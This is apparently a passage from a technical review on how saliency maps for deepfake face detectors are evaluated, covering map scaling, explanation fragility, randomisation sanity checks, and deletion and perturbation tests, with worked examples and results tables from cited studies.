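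The way maps are displayed can create differences between them and hide others. Most software scales each map to its own maximum, so a peak of 0.02 looks the same as a peak of 2. For Grad-CAM at the last layer of a network with the CAM ending, each cell's value is the amount it adds to the logit. Starting from a logit of 0, a cell with a value of 2 raises the probability of "fake" from 0.5 to 0.88, whereas a cell with a value of 0.02 raises it to 0.505. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a study of rock grains, cautions that colours in different panels are not comparable because each map has its own scale.

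Rescaling also makes weak maps look busier. If the peak is 0.02 and the rest of the map fluctuates around 0.01, the rest appears at about half strength. The same fluctuations would be invisible next to a peak of 2. *ForensicFlow* (2025) reports diffuse maps for real faces and concentrated ones for fakes, and takes this as confirmation that its detector uses genuine forensic signals. Without the original values, a reader can't tell whether the detector had widespread evidence in the real faces or hardly any.

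Using one colour scale for the whole set or printing each map's maximum value beside it solves this. If only location matters, a researcher can divide each map by its sum so that its values add up to 1. Averaging these rescaled maps gives a face with almost no evidence as much weight as a face with a great deal. If the original maps are averaged instead, a few faces with strong evidence dominate the result.

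### How easily a single map changes

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much a map can change when the image barely changes. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The label stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces how an image's activations differ from those of a reference image. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it more. One moved the highlight from a truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a truck.

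The reason lies in how fast the gradient changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the score. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a deep network with 150,528 inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the gradient, even if they barely move the score.

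These results weaken claims about single pixels more than claims about regions. In a 224 × 224 image, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%, so an overlap just under 30% is low but far above chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. They did not test Grad-CAM, whose grid is too coarse to show changes between neighbouring pixels.

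They also argue that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This defends the gradient as a measurement, but it does not help a developer who wants to know what a detector relies on in a face, since two copies of the face that look identical would produce different maps.

Later work tries to reduce curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that curvature sets an upper limit on how far a gradient map can change while the output stays constant, and that smoothing the ReLU's corner lowers this limit. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained to have low curvature gave visibly steadier maps under random noise. SmoothGrad steadies the map without changing the network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*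 derives a bound on how fast the SmoothGrad map can change, and this bound falls with the square of the noise level.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* raises a different problem, which is that a map can change when the model's behaviour does not. The paper compares two networks that give identical outputs. The second receives each image with a fixed picture $m$ added, and cancels the addition by changing each first-layer constant from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$. When $m$ was a pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the gradient-times-input map of a handwritten digit, and in Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline tested. SmoothGrad inherits the behaviour of whichever method it averages.

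One reply is that these methods measure from a reference point, and zero stands for a different picture in each network, so the maps measure different things. Using a black image as the baseline removed the discrepancy for Integrated Gradients when the change was a uniform shift in brightness, but not when it was the checkered boxes. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because all activations after the first layer are the same in both networks. A single detector receives all its images in one encoding, so the effect cannot explain why its maps differ between faces. It matters when readers compare maps from two teams that prepare their images differently.

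### Separating the causes

A developer can find out where variation comes from by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Keep fixed | What a large difference in the map suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The random noise in SmoothGrad | Face and detector | Too few noisy copies |
| The random start of training | Face, method and training data | The map depends on the particular training run |
| Left and right in the image | Detector and method | The map depends on position in the frame |
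| The face, with maps aligned | Detector and method | Faces or forgeries differ in their evidence |

The easiest cause to check is the random noise that SmoothGrad adds. Suppose the mouth's share of the map has a standard deviation of 0.12 across faces, but only 0.03 when the developer repeats SmoothGrad on the same face. The variances are 0.0144 and 0.0009, so sampling noise accounts for about 6% of the variation across faces. If it accounted for most of the variation, averaging over more noisy copies would help; four times as many would halve the sampling error. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies how maps converge when averaged over noisy or otherwise altered copies of an image. Plain Grad-CAM has no random draws, so the equivalent check is to add faint noise to the face and see whether the map changes.

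*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps across retrained copies of the same network. The networks predicted how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, which is a different task from detecting fakes. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each of six architectures and, for each picture, correlated the maps from all 45 pairs of copies within an architecture. The maps were mostly stable within an architecture, particularly for EfficientNetB3 and for a network trained with the Barlow Twins method, and more so for pictures that people judged authentic. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

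The stability within architectures comes partly from the study's design. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained layers, so all ten copies had the same feature maps and differed only in the small network on top and in how the data was split. Copies of a detector with all layers trained could vary more. Summaries over a whole dataset may be more stable than single maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), correlations between rankings of image regions stayed stable across training runs for two architectures.

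Mirroring an image tests whether a network responds to part of the face or to a position in the frame. The developer flips the image, computes the map, flips the map back and compares it with the original. The two maps match if the bright spot moved with the face, but not if it stayed on the same side of the frame. Sun and colleagues noticed that their network highlighted one of an actress's eyes much more than the other, and a mirrored photograph would show whether it was responding to that eye or to that side. A spot in the exact centre of the frame passes this test whatever its cause, so the developer also needs to shift the crop by 20 or 30 pixels and check whether the spot follows the nose.

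### Maps averaged on an aligned face

Averaging maps from different faces pixel by pixel does not work, because the mouth is in a different place in each picture. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, solved this by fitting a three-dimensional face model to every photograph. They covered small patches of the face one at a time, measured how much the network's confidence fell, and recorded each fall at the matching point on a standard frontal face. They then averaged the resulting maps over many photographs.

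Single maps varied with pose, lighting and anything that covered part of the face. A pattern emerged in the average map after about 100 photographs and hardly changed after 1,000. John and colleagues suggest that face networks therefore rely consistently on a few features, but an average stabilizes even when the individual maps differ widely. Even if the mouth's share has a standard deviation of 0.30 across faces, a very wide spread, the average over 1,000 faces has a standard error of only about 0.01. If a detector's maps put all their weight on the mouth for half the faces and none there for the other half, the mouth's average share is a steady 50%, although no single map shows that share. The average needs to come with a measure of spread, or with separate averages for each kind of forgery.

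Some recent measures cover many images but share this weakness. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compares maps of retinal scans between groups of patients. It scales every map to a total of 1, averages the maps within each group and scores the similarity of the averages from 0 to 1. It also compares patients with the same severity of disease, because severity changes the maps. The equivalent for fake faces would be to compare groups within one kind of forgery. However, if half the maps in one group highlight the eyes and half the mouth, while every map in the other group highlights both equally, the averages are identical and the score is perfect.

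*Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses entropy to measure how scattered a detector's maps are, and averages it over all the public test images while degrading their quality. The average is better evidence than a few examples, but entropy ignores location. Maps that mark a small spot on the nose of one face and on the ear of the next have the same low entropy as maps that always mark a small spot on the mouth. Correlating aligned maps between pairs of faces would measure consistency more directly.

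### What variation and steadiness are evidence of

How much a detector's maps vary from image to image is not a reliable sign of whether it has learned a rule, though people tend to take steady maps to mean that it has and varying maps to mean that it has not. Maps should vary if a detector uses the mouth in reenactments and the seam in face swaps, or if a network recognises one actor by the nose and another by wrinkles.

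John and colleagues' averaged maps show the opposite case, in which the map is steady because the network relies on the same shortcut from image to image. Their gender classifier concentrated on the corners of the eyes, where they had expected the jaw, cheeks and mouth to matter. Many of the celebrities in its training photographs wore make-up, so they suspected that it had learned to use eye make-up as a cue. They tested this on a few photographs of people with and without make-up. Make-up lowered the network's confidence in "male" for every man they tried, and its absence lowered the confidence in "female" for the women, though by less. In some cases the predicted gender changed. So few photographs can't show how often this happens, but the comparison changes the suspected cue, which a map alone cannot do.

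Maps can also look alike from image to image because of the method and the way the images are cropped. John and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and two related methods most often highlighted the centre of the face, whatever the network's task. Maps that ignore the model can be even more alike. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) included such maps as controls in a study of product photographs with local AI edits. A central blob, identical for every picture, had its peak inside the edited region in 56% of 200 pictures. A map of each picture's edges did so in 65%, more than any method that used the detector and produced a usable map for every picture.

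Variation between maps is more informative when it follows something the researcher controls, such as which part of a face is fake. If the bright area moves when only the lighting changes, the detector or the method is sensitive to lighting. Unrelated faces differ in all these ways at once, so the amount of variation among their maps is weak evidence of the detector's quality.

### Why a few examples are not enough

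Suppose a developer draws maps for 20 fakes and finds the brightest area on the mouth in 18. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the brightest area could be elsewhere in almost a third of all fakes. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The lower limit is only 61% for six out of six, and 21% for one out of one.

All these intervals assume that the developer drew the images at random from the fakes in question and decided in advance what counts as "on the mouth". Published examples are rarely chosen this way. The six images from Castaneda and colleagues were hand-picked, so they give no basis for an interval. If a developer looks at 50 maps, finds 20 on the mouth and prints only those 20, every printed example will show the mouth marked, although only 40% of the maps marked it. Large samples can also be selective. Pu and colleagues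 used the face in each video on which CapsuleForensics was most confident, so their labels may not describe the faces on which it was unsure.

Related images also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Twenty frames from four videos contain only four people, four backgrounds and four lighting conditions. If maps from the same video have a correlation of 0.5, those 20 frames carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and the interval around 90% widens to about 52% to 99%. Kuturin and colleagues had this problem with their full set of 368 edited pictures, which came from only 217 scenes. When they resampled whole scenes instead of single pictures, their intervals widened by 4.8% to 63.7%, and the largest increase is equivalent to losing almost two thirds of the sample.

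A claim about fake faces therefore needs a random sample of videos, or of people if several videos show the same person. The sample also has to include every generator the claim mentions, with a separate count for each. A pooled figure of 90% could combine 100% on nine common generators with 0% on a tenth, where the detector may be relying on something quite different.

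## Whether a map depends on what the model learned

If a method produces much the same map whatever the network has learned, even a large random sample of its maps is no evidence about a detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on wrong labels. In both cases the network lacks the knowledge the map is supposed to reveal, so the map should change.

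### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image on the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the last layer and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the layer below as well, and continue down until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a convolutional network for everyday photographs, randomising it in 17 stages. They also tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). In a variant of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

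For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of the two small datasets, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising the pictures. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

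They used four similarity measures. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one with the signs and one without. The others were structural similarity and a correlation between the directions of local edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
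|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stays almost the same | Fails, in the overall verdict |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Keeps the object's outline but loses the original signs | Same |

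Guided backpropagation failed most strikingly. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, then to the same network with random weights. The two maps looked almost identical. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depend on whether the comparison uses signs. On Inception v3, a viewer could still make out a bird in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between magnitudes stayed high. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. With random gradients, a bright pixel gets a large value of random sign, so the magnitudes reproduce the photograph. Kokhlikyan, Miglani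 and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also traced the similarity to this multiplication. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the labels and removes pixels that don't favour the chosen one, which lets gradient times input pass. This repair offers little for a detector with a single logit, because there are no other labels to compare.

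### How an untrained network draws edges

SmoothGrad passes, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, its map turns into a noisy drawing of the image's edges rather than pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues found a likely reason in a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Take the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter with the arbitrary weights −3, 1 and 1. Where the filter covers three equal pixels, the result is −1 or −5, so the ReLU switches it off. Only at the two positions where the filter straddles the edge is the result positive (3 and 7). Ignoring the ends of the row, the gradient of the total with respect to the eight pixels is

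$$0,\; 0,\; -3,\; -2,\; 2,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0$$

The map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Different weights would change the map's values, and a filter that stays active over uniform areas would give them a constant value instead of zero. The edge would usually still stand out. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens in networks with many layers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output, particularly those from guided backpropagation. An edge drawing of a bird outlines the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will find the drawing convincing.

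This mistake is especially easy to make with faces, because in most portraits the strongest edges are at the eyes, nostrils and lips, while the cheeks and forehead are smooth. A map that only traced edges would therefore seem to show that a detector relies on facial features, on real faces as well as fake ones, but it would not show what changes the detector's score. In Kuturin and colleagues' study of edited product photographs, deleting the regions marked by an edge drawing never had a demonstrably larger effect than deleting random ones.

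A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid is too coarse to trace an eyelid, but its brightest cells may still be those covering the parts of the image with the most contrast. A developer can check by randomising the detector's weights and drawing the maps again. If the mouth is as bright as before, its brightness did not come from training. Many detectors start from weights learned on everyday photographs, so it also helps to draw maps for that starting network with a random final layer. Maps that look the same before and after training on fakes don't show what the detector learned about forgery.

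### When both maps may be right

An unchanged map doesn't always mean the method is at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit. Trained and untrained networks can respond only to that digit, so correct maps for the two could look alike. They suspect a similar effect in everyday photographs with one object in the centre.

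They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should change with training. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit picture, then trained one network to name what was added and another to name the digit. Both were right on 99% of test pictures. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It was right about 77% of the time.

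In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both marked the relevant object. For the espresso and baboon pictures, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the maps from an untrained network and from one trained only on everyday photographs covered both. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) likewise concludes that a failed test applies to a combination of method, network and task rather than to the method in general.

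This reply is limited because Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and showed only a few. Their results also don't help someone who uses guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps of such photographs look almost the same for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, which is a problem whether the method or the photographs are at fault. Guided backpropagation also draws nearly the same map for the classes "cat" and "dog" when a photograph contains both animals, so it may show which objects a network ignores altogether but not which class an object supports.

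Face crops are closer to MNIST images than to the paired photographs because one centred object fills the frame. If a detector's map still highlights the mouth after randomisation, the developer can't tell whether the method is insensitive or the crop contains little else to highlight. A fairer test would be to train one detector on fakes with only the mouth altered and another on fakes with only the eyes altered, then compare their maps of the same face.

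### How the similarity score treats noise and smoothness

Another line of criticism concerns the measurement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that structural similarity favours noisy maps. For two maps A and B, the part of the score that compares contrast and pattern within a small window is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

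where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the pixel values, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For maps scaled from −1 to 1, $C$ is usually 0.0036. Suppose the two maps are unrelated, so the covariance is zero. If both are grainy, with a variance of 0.1, this part of the score is about 0.02. If both are nearly flat within the window, with a variance of 0.0001, it is about 0.95.

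A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly. In the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, two maps of pure noise had a structural similarity below 0.001. Plain gradient maps are grainy, which may explain part of their low similarity.

Smooth maps can score too high on structural similarity. When the weights of Inception v3 were randomized, Grad-CAM's score stayed among the highest, along with those of the two guided methods, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. They measured similarity in windows of 5 × 5 pixels, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map changes little over 5 pixels. Its high score may therefore reflect its smoothness more than a failure to respond to the weights.

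Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely if the lower layers are intact. They randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and explained its output with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units along the way. In their example photographs, the maps still marked facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish, and still left skin, grass and the surface of a lake unmarked. The intact layers hardly respond to smooth surfaces, so later layers receive little signal from those areas, whether they are trained or random.

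Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. For example, suppose two equally large groups of activations are weighted randomly, and one group is five times as strong as the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the strong group's weighted total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it in only about 6% of draws. So if a detector's lower layers respond strongly to lips, its map can stay bright there even after the upper layers have lost everything they learned about forgery.

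In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may affect the output even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals and the map barely changed, as it should. These objections apply only to partial randomisation, so a map that stays the same after all the trained weights have been replaced still fails the test.

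### Repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage that noise gives some methods. One version of their test randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad then scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the original gap.

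Their other version doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures how varied the values in each map are, using entropy, and reports the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}$$

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a random map. However, entropy ignores position, so the score would be 0 if randomisation only moved a bright patch from the mouth to the ear. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all results were between 0.52 and 0.74.

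The ranking of methods has therefore not held up. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether a map responds to randomisation at all. Every method Hedström and colleagues tried, including guided backpropagation, passes this version of the test because its maps change to some degree. Yona and Greenfeld worry that such a test is too weak to distinguish between methods. The test can still expose a particular failure, such as the X-ray maps that nobody could tell apart. The warning against judging maps by their looks doesn't depend on any similarity score.

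The test is also still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls for at least one of the two original tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses randomisation to argue that the regions its maps highlight in hand signs depend on the learned weights rather than on edges in the picture.

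### A map can pass and mark the wrong place

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the model's weights. A faithful map must do this and also mark the right places. Suppose a developer takes a method that passes and turns every map upside down. Flipping doesn't change how much the maps from before and after randomisation differ, so the altered method also passes, even though it marks the forehead when the detector relies on the mouth.

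Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, give a less artificial example. They randomised ten layers in several convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on photographs of pets, and the maps of all five methods they tested, including Grad-CAM, changed moderately or strongly. They also selected the brightest pixels in each map, equal in number to the pixels the animal covered, and measured the share that fell on the animal. For Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks that had trained successfully, which were nearly perfect classifiers with AUCs of at least 0.98, the average share was between 36% and 46%. Randomly chosen pixels would have scored about 30%, because that is how much of the picture the animals covered.

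This may come from the networks rather than from Grad-CAM, because the networks may really use the background. The weight test cannot distinguish the two explanations. It also cannot show that a detector's maps are reliable for every kind of fake. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, an Xception detector trained on reenactments had an AUC below 0.67 on every set of face swaps. Its maps could still pass the weight test, but on a face swap they would explain a score that poorly indicates whether the face is fake.

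## Whether removing the highlighted region changes the decision

A researcher can test whether a map marks the right places by changing those places and running the model again. If a detector relies on the mouth, replacing the mouth should lower the "fake" score more than replacing a piece of forehead of the same size. Unlike localisation, this deletion test doesn't require knowing in advance where the evidence is. *RISE* (2018), which introduced one of the standard versions, argues that overlap with a hand-drawn box can't establish whether a map shows the true cause of a decision.

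### Deletion curves and the area over them

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their value in the map.
2. Record the model's score on the intact image.
3. Replace the top region with a fill, such as black, grey or a blur, and record the score again.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.

The scores form a curve that should fall steeply at first if the map is faithful. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, summarises it as the average drop. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), slightly simplified, $s$ is the score, $x$ the image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ the number of replacements:

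$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives a fake face a logit of 4, which is the sum of contributions from the mouth (2), the eyes (1), the cheeks (0.5) and the background (0.5).

| Order of removal | Logit after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth, eyes, cheeks, background | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |
| Random order, on average | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0 |
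| Background, cheeks, eyes, mouth | 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 |

Even the worst possible map scores 1.5, because every order eventually removes everything. An AOPC of 2.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that a random order scores 2.0. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) plots its curves relative to a random order. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) instead compares removal from the top of the ranking with removal from the bottom, which gives a gap of 1.0 here. According to that paper, the gap depends on the classifier and the fill as well as on the map.

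*RISE* reports the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. It also defines an insertion test, which starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the top regions back, and a good map makes the score rise quickly. The two tests can rank maps differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply focused maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. The paper prefers deletion because its first few steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

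### The hole as a confounder

Deleting even one region can make an image very different from the training data. If a classifier wasn't trained on faces with a black square over the mouth, its score may change because the evidence is gone or because the square is unusual, and the test can't separate these causes. In a fake-face detector, the square could also raise the score for "fake", because its border is a sharp transition in the middle of a face, somewhat like the seam of a bad face swap.

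One answer is to train the model on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the source of the earlier result that favoured VarGrad over SmoothGrad, does this with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, the researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures the networks' accuracy. The paper repeats the training five times for every method and every amount of removal, which takes a lot of computation. Gowrisankar and Thing cite an estimate that testing eight methods on ResNet50 would take about 241 days with eight graphics processors.

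A more basic problem is that ROAR tests different networks from the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR is more a measure of which features of the dataset are useful. For example, a detector might rely only on the mouth, although the fakes also have a visible seam. That detector fails when the mouth is removed, but one retrained without the mouth learns to use the seam and stays accurate. ROAR therefore gives a poor score to a map that was right about the original detector.

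Retraining also introduces new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the maps mark the mouth on fakes and the nose on real faces, the network can predict the label from which region is missing.

ROAR also tends to favour smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small everyday photographs in which Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA, a method with more detailed maps. The lead disappeared when the InputIBA maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates instead of retraining the model.

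Another answer is to use a less conspicuous fill. Blur avoids hard black borders but erases fine detail that a detector may use. A generative model could paint in a convincing mouth, but Kuturin and colleagues reject this option because the painted region would contain the kind of trace their detector should find. For edited images, they describe a better option, which is to fill the region with pixels from the unedited source.

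Each fake in FaceForensics++ comes from a real video, so a researcher could put the original mouth back into a reenacted face and see whether the classifier's "fake" score falls. The face stays complete, though the repair may leave a new seam. This method can't test regions that the software never altered, because they are the same in both versions, or wholly generated faces, which have no source image.

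### Why deletion may suit face detectors badly

Gowrisankar and Thing argue that deleting the highlighted region is a sensible test for object classifiers but not for fake-face detectors. A network that recognises goldfish has learned what goldfish look like, so painting over the fish should lower the "goldfish" score. A fake-face detector has learned patterns in eyes, noses and mouths. Painting over the mouth removes a possible flaw, but it also removes a feature that the training faces had. A lower "fake" score would mean that the detector rates the damaged face as more likely to be real, and there is no reason to expect that.

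One test used an Xception detector that correctly labelled 84% of the Deepfakes images in FaceForensics++. The test replaced the top 15% of pixels from each of five explanation methods with zeros, random values or a blur of the neighbouring pixels. Accuracy never fell below 84%, and it rose with every method. Replacing the top 15 superpixels, or segments, gave the same result. All the test images were fakes, so the higher accuracy means that the detector labelled more of them fake after the highlighted regions were replaced.

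Insertion failed in a different way. The detector classified every fully blurred Deepfakes image as real, and restoring the top 15% of pixels chosen by any of the methods did not change this. On another dataset, Celeb-DF, it classified 74.82% of the blurred images as fake. Restoring the pixels chosen by RISE raised this to 97.17%, but restoring those chosen by Grad-CAM lowered it to 62.28%, and those chosen by SOBOL lowered it to 20.58%.

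The Deepfakes results suggest that mixing sharp and blurred pixels affects the decision more than the blur itself. The classifier labeled fully blurred images as real, but was more likely to label sharp images with some blurred pixels as fake. The boundaries between sharp and blurred pixels may resemble blending traces, although Gowrisankar and Thing did not test this.

These results are a good reason not to rank maps by a detector's accuracy after deletion. Deletion could still be a useful test, because the experiments didn't compare it with deleting randomly chosen pixels. If random deletion had raised accuracy to 99% and map-guided deletion had raised it only to 90%, the map would have located something that matters to the detector. Accuracy is also a crude measure, since it changes only when a score crosses the threshold.

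### Changing pixels slightly instead of deleting them

Gowrisankar and Thing propose a test that leaves the face intact. They take a real image and the fake made from it, in which the face has nearly the same position. They compute a map for the real image and find the segment it marks most strongly, which covers about 1% of the image. They then alter the same segment of the fake, by amounts too small for a person to notice, to search for a version that the detector classifies as real. These changes should succeed more often when the map is better, so lower detector accuracy indicates a better map.

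| Method that chose the segment | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the image | 84.0% | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 32.3% | 42.8% | 83.0% |
| SOBOL | 53.1% | 65.6% | 88.0% |
| XRAI, which pools Integrated Gradients over segments | 57.1% | 75.6% | 89.6% |
| RISE | 58.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| LIME | 61.6% | 80.0% | 92.1% |

Grad-CAM came first and LIME last on all three kinds of fake. But XRAI came first with the same detector on Celeb-DF, and a different method came first for each of three versions of MesoNet, a smaller network. Image size also affected the results. The table uses 256 × 256 pixel images, although the Xception detector was trained on 299 × 299. At the larger size, Grad-CAM was still the best method for Deepfakes, but it lowered the accuracy only from 94.2% to 64.5%.

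Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, object that a map of a real image explains why the detector called that image real, while users mostly want to know why it called an image fake. They therefore computed the map on the fake image and altered the one, two or three segments the map ranked highest. They used an EfficientNetV2 detector and 1,270 images for each kind of fake. The table gives the detector's accuracy after changes to the top three segments.

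| Method that chose the segments | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the image | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SHAP, which divides the score among image parts | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |

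LIME, the worst method in the earlier study, was the best on three of the four kinds of fake and close behind SHAP on the fourth. Part of its lead may come from the design of the test, which alters whole segments. LIME scores whole segments, so Tsigos and colleagues could use its own ranking, but they had to average the other methods' maps over each segment. They also averaged Grad-CAM++ over all the convolutional layers instead of using the last one, so the Grad-CAM++ result is a poor guide to ordinary Grad-CAM.

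To compare the two tests, Tsigos and colleagues ran both on the same detector with 150 images per kind of fake. On Deepfakes, using LIME to choose the segments lowered the detector's accuracy to 10.1% in Tsigos and colleagues' own test, the best result of the five methods. In Gowrisankar and Thing's test, LIME lowered it only to 36.7%, the worst of the five. SOBOL did best in that test on three kinds of fake, and SHAP did best on NeuralTextures. The ranking of explanation methods thus depends heavily on whether the researcher explains the real image or the fake.

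Neither study altered randomly chosen segments for comparison. A search for tiny changes that fool a detector may succeed in many parts of a face, so some of the fall from 84.0% to 32.3% would probably have happened without any map. The differences between methods are more informative, but they show only that one map did better than another. A developer wants to know which region produced the detector's original score, and that is not necessarily the region where carefully chosen changes can fool it.

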